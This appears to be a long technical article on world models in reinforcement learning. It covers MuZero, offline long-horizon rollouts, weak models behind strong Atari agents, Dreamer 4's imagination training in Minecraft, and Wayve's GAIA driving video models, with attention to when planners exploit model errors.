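$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat{\mathcal{T}}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{\mathcal{T}}}(\pi),$$

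where $J$ is the expected return. In other words, $\pi$ is better in reality and $\pi'$ is better in the model.

In the example of the parked van, slowing down is the better choice if the chance of a pedestrian stepping out is above about 1 in 430. A model that predicts 1 in 200 when the true chance is 1 in 100 underestimates the risk by half, but it still ranks slowing down first. A prediction of 1 in 450 when the true chance is 1 in 400 is much more accurate, yet it leads the model to rank keeping speed first, which is the worse choice.

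The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable. If policies can change their rule over time, any model that does not rank them all exactly as reality does must reverse the order of at least one pair, except when every policy has the same value. Even restricting the agent to a short list of policies does not guarantee safety. But the definition counts reversals that hardly matter, as in the second van example, where the wrong choice is worse by only about 0.06. The paper therefore adds a relaxed definition and derives a planning horizon within which exploitation under that definition cannot occur.

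### Why short rollouts help, and when they don't

DreamerV3 and MuZero train on short rollouts and use a learned value to estimate the rewards after the last step, so errors have few steps to accumulate. Replanning before every action, as MuZero does, also limits errors because each plan starts from the latest observation. Spieler and Behnke found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when their planner swung up a two-part pendulum. They suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning were responsible.

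However, the learned value has errors too. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, split the estimated return of an $H$-step rollout into two parts:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat{r}_{t+j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H\, Q(\hat{h}_{t+H}, \hat{a}_{t+H}).$$

The first part is the predicted rewards, and the second is the learned value of the last action, given the history $\hat{h}$ up to that point. At a discount of 0.997, this value keeps 96% of its weight after 15 steps but only 21% after 512. A short rollout therefore depends heavily on the learned value, although it limits the errors of the dynamics.

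This matters most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try an action to check whether its estimated value is too high. Ni and colleagues' system, NEUBAY, trains several models on the same data and stops a rollout when their predictions disagree too much. Its rollouts usually lasted between 64 and 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading methods that use short rollouts or penalise unfamiliar actions, and it beat the previous best results on seven. Versions of NEUBAY with short rollouts failed because they greatly overestimated values.

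*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that longer rollouts led to better policies within the range it tested. Its robots received a reward only for success, and longer rollouts were more likely to reach that reward. The best rollout length seems to depend on whether the dynamics or the learned value is less reliable.

### What MuZero's model gets right

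Grimm and colleagues' theory links MuZero's training loss to correct values only for the policy that collected the data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far the accuracy extends beyond that policy in practice. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and fully observable, which suits MuZero.

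He and colleagues compared the discounted sum of rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the real sum. When the actions came from the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons. It grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were the lengths used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

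They then tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. Each model was also most accurate for the policy the agent had at that stage of training, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later. Searching longer will not find a better policy if the model doesn't predict a higher return for it.

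To test how this affected planning, He and colleagues removed the value network and estimated the value at the end of each search path by taking random actions in the model. They ran the search both with MuZero's usual policy prior and with equal priors for all actions.

With equal priors, search in the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much worse than search with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the usual prior, search improved on the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The prior kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues measured smaller value errors along the paths guided by the prior.

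These tests are harsher than normal use, because MuZero usually has its value network. With that network, search gave much better results than the policy alone throughout training in all three environments. He and colleagues suspect that much of the model's benefit comes from helping the network represent values and policies, and less from discovering new behaviour through search.

### Longer searches

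If the model were perfect, more search should help, or at least do no harm. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested trained MuZero agents with different search times. In Go, MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but it kept getting stronger as search time increased to 10 seconds, and it matched AlphaZero, which searches using the exact rules.

In Atari, where MuZero had trained with 50 simulations per move, the average score rose only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100 per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models were less accurate. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which means following the policy network without any search. By the end of training, the policy had apparently learned most of what the search could add.

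Search during training mattered more. In Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and removed the search. The agent learned more slowly and its final score was much lower. With search, MuZero learned to play well even with only six simulations per move in training, fewer than the game's eight possible actions. More simulations raised the score considerably, though.

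### Planning to learn and planning to act

MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose the actions that produce its training data, and to choose actions after training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied these three uses separately on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9 × 9 board. The paper scales scores so that an untrained policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

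| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, apart from one-step lookahead for training targets | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of planning therefore came during training. Search after training was important mainly in Go and the pendulum task. This fits with the fact that DreamerV3 succeeds without searching when it acts, and with the modest gains that Spieler and Behnke's planner brought on some tasks.

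The search did not need to be deep. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Too much search could do harm. With 625 simulations per move after training, many more than the agents had trained with, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the normal number. (This test left out Go.)

To test whether the learned model caused that drop, Hamrick and colleagues replaced it with the real simulator. The median gain was only about 2 points. The score more than doubled in Ms. Pac-Man, but the simulator also contained hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

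They then replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action whether or not the policy favours it. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model. In that case the value network was the only learned part still in use, so its errors must have caused the collapse. Its estimates were apparently unreliable after actions that the policy rarely took, which the new search also tried. He et al. found that the learned dynamics are unreliable for such actions too. MuZero's training therefore doesn't provide the accurate model and values that a planner needs when it departs far from the policy's usual behaviour.

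### New levels and new tasks

Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search helps in unfamiliar mazes by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Ms. Pac-Man and evaluating them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply with more. Search with the real simulator helped more, but scores stayed well below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes.

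*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of the 16 ProcGen games and tested it on new levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a similar agent trained with Q-learning scored 0.36. Teaching that agent to predict rewards and values five steps ahead gave it a richer training signal and raised its score to 0.45, even though it didn't use the predictions to plan. The full MuZero, which also plans, scored 0.50.

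Anand and colleagues then added *self-supervised* losses, which train the network to predict its own future observations or latent states. Learning to reconstruct images raised MuZero's score to 0.57. Learning to recognise which future image belongs to the current situation raised it to 0.63, and learning to predict future latent states raised it to 0.64. In the game Chaser, decoders fitted to MuZero's latent states could recover the character's exact position only at the current step. With image reconstruction added to training, they could recover the position several steps ahead. EfficientZero's consistency loss had a similar effect.

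The extra losses helped only when the training data was varied. They made almost no difference with 10 training levels per game, but the gain was large with 100 or more. They also did not help with new tasks. After training on 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, MuZero succeeded in 17.7% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, compared with 18.5% when image reconstruction was added and 10.8% for Q-learning. Anand and colleagues suggest that the training data covered too little outside the training tasks, and that the agent still had to find out what the new task rewarded.

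### Weak models behind strong agents

Agents and models improve together during training, so an agent can score well even when its model is poor. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the models separately from the agents' original policies. They trained five agents with different kinds of world model on about two hours of play, then froze each model and discarded the policy. They trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the original agent's reinforcement-learning method, and tested it in the real game. In Pong, the first player to reach 21 points wins, so scores run from −21 to 21.

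| Agent | What its model predicts | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Latent states | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | Images, by diffusion | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | Latent states | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | Image tokens | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | Latent states | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Every new policy did much worse than the original. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on all 26 Atari100k games for every agent except DIAMOND, which would have needed about 17 days of computing per game. DreamerV3's new policies did worse than the originals in 23 games, TWISTER's and Simulus's in 22 each, and STORM's in all 26. Each agent had only one training run, so individual scores are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent.

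They also let a separate policy, trained in real Pong, play inside each frozen model. The generated games had looked consistent when the agents' own policies played, but now the ball vanished or reversed direction for no reason, a paddle disappeared, and in STORM's model the paddle did not respond to the controls. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that a model is most reliable for the behaviour it was trained on.

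The vanishing ball suggested a repair. Like the distant pedestrian in the earlier example, the ball covers too few pixels to affect the average image error much. Lu and colleagues used an image-segmentation model to mark the ball in each training image, then added a second reconstruction loss for the marked area only:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2.$$

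Here $B$ is the set of pixel values that belong to the ball, $|B|$ is the number of those values, $x_i$ is a real pixel value and $\hat{x}_i$ is the predicted one. The loss is zero if the image contains no ball. Dividing by $|B|$ gives a small ball as much influence on the loss as a large one.

To test it, they trained new models with and without the extra loss on one fixed set of recordings, then trained the same kind of image-based policy in each model.

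| Model | Without the ball loss | With the ball loss |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The ball loss helped four of the five models, but none of the new policies won on average. The comparison favours the ball loss, because Lu and colleagues tried three weights for it and reported the one with the best score in the real game. For DreamerV3, the other two weights both gave −21.0, worse than no ball loss. The method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters, and it can't fix errors that have no location in the image, such as STORM's unresponsive paddle.

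### Which remedies have support

Some agents do much worse when their world model stops learning from new data. Lu and colleagues extended the original training by half, but stopped updating the world model at different points while the policy continued to learn. DreamerV3 scored 1.0 when its model kept learning and −19.0 or worse when it did not. DIAMOND fell from 20.8 to between 11.4 and 16.2. But Simulus did not get worse, and STORM's results showed no clear pattern, so constantly correcting the model with new data explains only part of how a weak model can train a strong policy.

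Theory and the experiments with MuZero's prior both support staying near known behaviour. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the simulation lemma, which limits the value error with two terms. The first is the model's error on the kind of data it learned from, and the second is the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. A policy that changes little keeps the second term small but has less room to improve.

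*Ensembles*, groups of models trained on the same data, help detect situations that the data doesn't cover well, because the models' predictions tend to differ more there. An agent can end a rollout when their disagreement is large, as NEUBAY does, or subtract the disagreement from the predicted reward. Subtracting it is a form of *pessimism*, which treats an uncertain outcome as a bad one.

Ni and colleagues use two slot machines to show how pessimism can lead to worse choices. The recordings cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays the first machine, even if the second is far better. An agent without this pessimism tries the second machine briefly, then settles on whichever pays more. It does slightly worse than the pessimistic agent if the second machine is bad and much better if it is good. In their larger tests, avoiding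 pessimism helped mainly when the recorded behaviour was poor. In driving, even a brief trial, such as passing a parked van, could mean hitting a child.

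## Dreamer 4: training an agent inside a video generator

Dreamer 4 learns from a fixed set of recordings, then improves its policy entirely inside the resulting world model. This offline imagination training collects no new data from the real environment that could correct the model's errors. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested it on Minecraft in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*.

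### Why the recurrent model had to go

DreamerV3's recurrent model is fast, but it suits narrow environments. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 received 64 × 64 images and a list of the items it carried, and it crafted with single commands. Dreamer 4 learns from 360 × 640 videos of people playing with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, on tasks from chopping trees to building elaborate bases. Hafner told the podcast TalkRL that the old model couldn't handle data this diverse. A player who turns around may find a river, a mountain or a monster, and a diffusion model can represent this range of possible next frames much better than the recurrent model.

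The obstacle to training an agent inside a video generator was speed. Hafner estimates that a standard diffusion transformer for video is about a thousand times slower than the RSSM. Dreamer 4 is about 30 times faster than such a transformer but 40 times slower than DreamerV3.

### Generating a frame from noise

Dreamer 4 uses a form of diffusion called *flow matching*. Training mixes a clean image $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

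$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1.$$

The signal level $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean). The network $f_\theta$ receives the mixture and predicts the *velocity*, the direction from the noise to the clean image. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \left\lVert f_\theta(x_\tau, \tau) - (x_1 - x_0)\right\rVert^2.$$

To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and takes $K$ steps of size $d = 1/K$, each time computing $x_{\tau+d} = x_\tau + d\,f_\theta(x_\tau,\tau)$.

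The steps normally have to be small. Suppose an "image" is a single number, −1 if a child comes out on the left of the van and +1 if on the right, with equal probability. Pure noise contains no information about the side, so the best prediction is the average, 0. One full step would always end at 0, which matches neither outcome. After a small step from slightly positive noise, however, the next prediction is closer to +1, and later steps continue in that direction. Typical diffusion models take 64 or more steps per image.

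A *shortcut model* needs far fewer steps because it also receives the step size $d$ as an input. For the smallest step, it trains with the loss above. For a larger step, the network first takes two steps of half the size, with velocities $b'$ and $b''$, and then learns to cover the same distance in one step with velocity $(b'+b'')/2$. As the step size is repeatedly doubled, the network learns where a long path ends, so it can go straight to −1 or +1 in one large step.

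Video generators often denoise a whole clip at once, but a policy has to choose an action after every frame. *Diffusion forcing* gives each frame of a training clip its own random signal level, so the network learns to denoise a frame whether its neighbours are clean, noisy or in between. It can then generate one frame at a time, starting each from pure noise and using the earlier frames as nearly clean context.

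### Predicting clean frames

Dreamer 4 combines the two methods in what Hafner and colleagues call *shortcut forcing*. A tokeniser first compresses each frame from 691,200 numbers to 8,192. The dynamics model receives the noisy compressed frames $\tilde{z}$, their signal levels, the step sizes and the actions $a$, and predicts the clean compressed frames, $\hat{z}_1 = f_\theta(\tilde{z}, \tau, d, a)$. For the smallest step, the loss is

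$$(0.9\tau + 0.1)\,\lVert \hat{z}_1 - z_1 \rVert^2.$$

The weight in front reduces the influence of very noisy frames, from which the model can learn little more than the average frame. For larger steps, training converts the prediction to a velocity, $(\hat{z}_1 - \tilde{z})/(1-\tau)$, and compares it with the average velocity of the two half-steps. It then multiplies the squared error by $(1-\tau)^2$ to undo the division by $1-\tau$.

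A velocity includes the noise $x_0$, so a network that predicts velocities has to reproduce a random pattern exactly. Slight mistakes leave fine-grained errors in the frame. These compound from frame to frame, a problem called *autoregressive drift*. Predicting the clean frame leaves less room for such errors because a clean frame has more structure.

Hafner and colleagues added their changes one after another, training each version for 48 hours. The last column gives the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real clips; lower is better.

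| Version | Frames per second | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion forcing, 64 steps per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 steps per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
| + shortcut training | 9.1 | 329 |
| + prediction of clean frames | 9.1 | 326 |
| + loss computed on clean frames | 9.1 | 151 |
| + weighting by signal level | 9.1 | 102 |
| + changes to architecture and training | 21.4 | 57 |

Predicting clean frames made almost no difference until the loss was also computed on clean frames. Much of the remaining speedup came from the transformer, where only one layer in four connects frames across time. The other layers relate parts of a single frame to each other. The finished model has 2 billion parameters and needs four passes per frame. On a single Nvidia H100 GPU, it generates 21 frames per second, just above Minecraft's 20.

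While generating, the model also adds a little noise to its past frames, which makes it less sensitive to flaws in them. (The paper gives their signal level as 0.1, which by its own convention would be almost pure noise. It presumably means 0.9.)

### From video to policy

Training has three phases. The first trains the tokeniser and then the dynamics model on video. If a recording has no action labels, a learned placeholder replaces the actions.

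The second phase adds a policy and a reward predictor. The transformer receives extra *agent tokens*, which contain the current task, such as "mine iron ore". Two small networks learn to predict the recorded player's next actions and rewards from these tokens. The agent tokens can use information from the video, but the video predictions cannot use information from the agent tokens. Otherwise, the model could learn that a player whose task is to mine iron tends to find it, and predict success whatever the player did. For a similar reason, the video loss applies only to clips chosen at random from the recordings, while the policy imitates clips in which the player completes a task.

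In the third phase, reinforcement learning improves the policy on generated rollouts. The transformer stays frozen, and only the policy and a new value network are updated. Each rollout starts from a recorded clip. The policy chooses actions, the model generates the frames that follow, and the reward predictor scores them. The value network learns from λ-returns, as in DreamerV3.

The policy loss differs from DreamerV3's. It sorts the imagined steps into a set $\mathcal{D}^+$, where the return was at least as high as the value network expected, and a set $\mathcal{D}^-$, where it was lower:

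$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\left[\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}})\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over one of the two sets in each of the first two terms, and over all imagined steps in the last. Minimising the loss makes actions in $\mathcal{D}^-$ less likely and actions in $\mathcal{D}^+$ more likely. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two sets have equal total weight, so if 900 steps went well and 100 went badly, each bad step counts nine times as much as each good one. Only the sign of the advantage matters, so tasks with large rewards can't dominate those with small ones, and the returns need no scaling. This works well for Minecraft, where each task is either completed or not, but it would be a drawback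 for a car, because a collision would count no more than any other below-average outcome.

The last term, with $\beta = 0.3$, penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the imitated policy. In an example Hafner gave TalkRL, the agent tried in imagination to craft pickaxes from kinds of rock that don't work in the real game, and the model produced a pickaxe. No human player had tried this, so the recordings contained no failures for the model to learn from. The penalty limits this kind of model exploitation by keeping the policy near behaviour that the recordings cover. In experiments left out of the paper, a few rounds of real play by the trained agent made the model much harder to exploit, and a weaker penalty was then enough.

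### Diamonds in seven episodes out of 1,000

The training data came from OpenAI's VPT project and consisted of 2,541 hours of play by contractors, along with their mouse and keyboard actions and a log of events such as crafting a tool. Hafner and colleagues ran each agent in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each in a new random world. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item.

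| Item | Dreamer 4 | Imitation from the world model | Imitation from Gemma 3 | Imitation from scratch | VPT (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
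| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from offline data alone, but it did so in only 0.7% of episodes. VPT had already found diamonds after 194,000 hours of online reinforcement learning, and DreamerV3 had found them through online play.

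Starting imitation learning from the world model instead of from scratch raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%, so the world model was useful even before any policy trained inside it. It was also a better starting point than Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on far more data, though not on predicting Minecraft. Reinforcement learning in imagination then raised the success rate from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time in successful episodes from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes.

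The offline VPT agent had learned from 270,000 hours of web video, about 100 times as much data as Dreamer 4. But during the test, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of 25 subtasks, from mining logs to mining diamonds, which VPT did not have. Without any task input, imitation from the world model produced an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes. It still produced a wooden pickaxe in 77.3% of episodes, while VPT never made one.

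Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model, which tests how the model responds to actions that the recordings may not contain. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with five in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures the player had not built.

### How much action-labelled video is needed

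Most video on the web comes without a record of anyone's actions. To find out how many action labels the world model needs, Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but hid most of the actions. They then measured how closely its predictions matched real recordings, using PSNR, which is based on the average pixel error, and SSIM, which compares local structure. Both scores are scaled so that a model trained without any actions gets 0% and a model trained with all of them gets 100%.

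| Actions available | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Only those from Minecraft's normal world, tested in its other two worlds | 76% | 80% |

The last row is the most surprising, because those other worlds have different blocks, creatures and landscapes, and the model's only training data from them was unlabelled video. However, the predictions covered just 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds, and average image similarity can hide errors in small objects, such as the vanishing ball in Pong. The agent that found diamonds was trained with all the action labels, so it is unclear how well a policy would do with only 100 hours of them.

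### Known limits and later work

Hafner and colleagues say the world model is far from a full copy of the game. Inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time. The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so a player who spends half a minute inside a house may find a different landscape when they leave.

Open reproductions have so far focused on the world model. According to Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026), a team backed by the company Reactor released code for the tokeniser and a 1.6-billion-parameter dynamics model in July 2026, but not yet for training the agent. *Dreamer-MC* offers a similar Minecraft model that only generates video. *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* includes all three phases, but its released agent learned only to catch a ball in a cup. None of these projects has reproduced the diamond result.

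*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a smaller, 350-million-parameter model trained with a similar method on 200 simulated control tasks. Errors occurred mainly in situations that were rare in the training data. The tokeniser redrew an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one, the dynamics model's predictions sometimes did not reflect the action, and in Pong the ball jumped back into play after a point.

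They then fine-tuned the model on new tasks, using 50 recordings of each, and used it to plan actions instead of training a policy in imagination. The table shows results on ten tasks absent from the original training. Prediction quality is measured relative to repeating the last frame, and the planning score ranges from 0 to 1.

| Source of the new recordings | Prediction quality (dB) | Planning score |
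|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen where the model seemed unreliable | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |

Recordings of random actions made the predicted video far more accurate but did not improve the decisions. The expert's recordings gave almost the same video quality but a much better planning score, probably because they covered the situations that matter for the task. With three episodes per task, small differences in the planning score are not reliable evidence.

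Mirror, introduced in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has since obtained diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4, without imagination training. In an offline test, it found them in 5.5% of 128 episodes. Dreamer 4's policy chooses an action, and its world model then predicts the next frame. Mirror instead starts by generating the frames that a skilled player would see next, and a second network works out which action leads there. Mirror never has to predict the result of an action that no player would take, so errors such as impossible pickaxes are less of a danger, but it depends on video of people who already play well.

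The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this design. Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters and was first trained on general web video, whereas Dreamer 4 has 2 billion and was trained only on Minecraft. Ryu and colleagues also had to write their own rules for moving from one subtask to the next, because Hafner and colleagues had not published theirs.

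## How video models of driving are built and controlled

Like Dreamer 4's world model, video models of driving consist mainly of a tokeniser, a network that generates compressed future frames, and a decoder. They also have to keep the views from several cameras consistent and show other road users, who move independently. The British company Wayve has built three such models, GAIA-1, GAIA-2 and GAIA-3. GAIA-1 and GAIA-2 don't predict rewards, so a separate program has to evaluate whether a generated future is good or bad.

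### One clip in GAIA-2

Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, describe a model that generates video for up to five cameras at once. Suppose these cameras record a car approaching the parked van. GAIA-2 works on about two seconds at a time, or 48 frames per camera, each 448 × 960 pixels. The tokeniser compresses each camera's video separately. It turns every eight frames into one grid of 14 × 30 positions, with 64 numbers at each position. For 24 frames, the compression is

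$$\frac{24 \times 448 \times 960 \times 3}{3 \times 14 \times 30 \times 64} = 384.$$

Each position covers 32 × 32 pixels, whereas most similar tokenisers use 8 × 8. The larger area makes generation faster, but a distant pedestrian may share one position with part of the van and the road. To preserve meaningful content, training pushes the compressed video to resemble the features of DINO, an image network that already distinguishes kinds of object.

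The whole window now has 12,600 tokens (6 time steps × 5 cameras × 14 × 30 positions). A transformer with 8.4 billion parameters processes them. To continue a recording, it keeps the first three time steps, about one second of video, as context and generates the next three from noise. Training uses flow matching, as in Dreamer 4, except that GAIA-2 predicts the velocity instead of the clean frame. The network receives the noisy future, the context, the car's actions and all other control inputs.

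Generation takes 50 denoising steps. The decoder then converts three time steps together into 24 frames, which reduces flicker. For a longer video, the window slides forward and the generated frames become the new context. If the context covers only one second, it no longer shows a child who walked behind a van two seconds ago.

Wayve trained GAIA-2 on about 25 million two-second clips from Britain, the United States and Germany, or roughly 14,000 hours if the clips don't overlap. The model generated a scene from scratch in 70% of the training examples and filled in a missing region in 10%. It predicted the future from the past, the task that matters most for a driving decision, in only the remaining 20%.

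### Next tokens or diffusion

GAIA-2's predecessor worked more like a language model. Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, turned each frame of 288 × 512 pixels into 576 tokens, each of them one of 8,192 possible codes. They placed text and action tokens between the frames and trained a transformer to predict the next image token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i} \ln p(z_{t,i} \mid z_{<t},\, z_{t,<i},\, c_{\le t},\, a_{<t}).$$

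Here $z_{t,i}$ is token $i$ of frame $t$, $c$ is the text and $a$ is the car's action. When the model always chose the most likely token, the video got stuck in a loop. When it sampled from all 8,192 codes, it sometimes drew a very unlikely one and then had to continue from a sequence unlike its training data. Sampling from the 50 most likely codes gave about the same variety as real frames. A separate diffusion decoder then produced the images and raised the frame rate from 6.25 to 25 per second.

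GAIA-1 generates 3,600 tokens, one after another, for each second of video from one camera. GAIA-2 instead updates all the tokens in its window at every denoising step, so 50 steps produce about a second of video from five cameras. Its tokens are also continuous numbers instead of discrete codes. Russell and colleagues say this gives smoother motion and more faithful images, but they did not compare the two designs with the same data and model size.

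GAIA-3 is about twice the size of GAIA-2, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025). Wayve's announcement gives much less detail than the papers on the earlier models.

| | GAIA-1 | GAIA-2 | GAIA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Next token, then a diffusion decoder | Latent diffusion | Not stated |
| Parameters | 9.4 billion (6.5 billion in the world model) | 8.4 billion, plus a tokeniser of 0.3 billion | 15 billion |
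| Training data | 4,700 hours in London | About 25 million two-second clips from three countries | 10 times more, from several continents |
| Cameras | One | Up to five | Not stated |

The training data for GAIA-1 and GAIA-2 is private, and neither paper tests a driving policy in the generated video. Hu and colleagues predicted GAIA-1's final loss from much smaller models, but this loss measures how well the model predicts image tokens, not how useful the predictions are to a driver. For GAIA-3, Wayve says that results in simulation closely match results on the road and that it now rejects one fifth as many synthetic tests. The announcement doesn't give the criteria for rejecting a test or any figures that would let an outsider check the match.

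### Control inputs

A driving model is more useful when users can specify part of the scene. NVIDIA's OmniDreams (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) takes more exact geometric inputs than the GAIA models. It generates camera images for a simulator that tracks the *ego vehicle* (the one being controlled) and everything around it.

| Input | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ego speed and curvature | Making the car brake, accelerate or turn | GAIA-1, GAIA-2 |
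| Future ego poses (positions and orientations) | Following an exact path chosen by a driving policy | OmniDreams |
| 3D boxes for other road users | Placing a cyclist or making a car cut in | GAIA-2, OmniDreams |
| Road layout | Choosing the number of lanes or type of junction (GAIA-2), or the exact position of every lane line (OmniDreams) | GAIA-2, OmniDreams |
| Text | Changing the weather, lighting or surroundings | All three |
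| Camera lens and position | Showing the scene as a different vehicle would record it | GAIA-2 |

Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of a turn, so it is tiny on a motorway and large in a car park. GAIA-2 compresses it with a version of DreamerV3's symlog function. A bend with a radius of 1 km would use 1% of an ordinary scale but uses 15% of the compressed one. Because an action changes the whole image, GAIA-2 uses the action to adjust the values in every layer of the network. Russell and colleagues found that this gave more accurate control than using *attention*, which lets a transformer's tokens draw information from other tokens or inputs. GAIA-2 uses attention for the boxes, road layout and text.

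GAIA-2 often receives only some of these inputs during training, so users can specify a single cyclist and let the model generate the rest of the scene. OmniDreams depends more on its inputs. Its simulator draws lane lines, signs and coloured boxes as each camera would see them from the ego vehicle's next positions, and the model turns this drawing into realistic video. The boxes come from a recording or a traffic simulator, so the video model does not normally determine whether a pedestrian steps into the road.

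Basant and colleagues ran standard detectors on the video to test whether it follows the drawing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the final single-camera model scored 0.40 for vehicles and 0.83 for lane lines. They don't report how the same detectors score on real video, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the detectors. They also report no score for pedestrians, who matter most in the example of the van.

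### Likely scenes and real risks

GAIA-2 can generate a scene from the car's actions alone. When Russell and colleagues gave it the speed of a car starting from rest, it generated a British traffic light turning green. Given the speed of a car slowing to a stop, it generated a London taxi ahead. GAIA-2 has learned which scenes usually accompany an action, as well as what the action causes.

This helps produce varied video but could mislead a planner. Recorded drivers who pass a parked van at full speed usually have a clear road. If a planner uses GAIA-2 to predict what happens when the car keeps its speed, the model may therefore generate a clear road, making the action look safer than it is. The risk is greater because GAIA-2 receives the actions for the whole window and generates its future frames together, so an early frame can depend on a later action. GAIA-1 predicts each frame using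 earlier actions only. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order for interactive models, in which each new observation depends on the history and the latest action.

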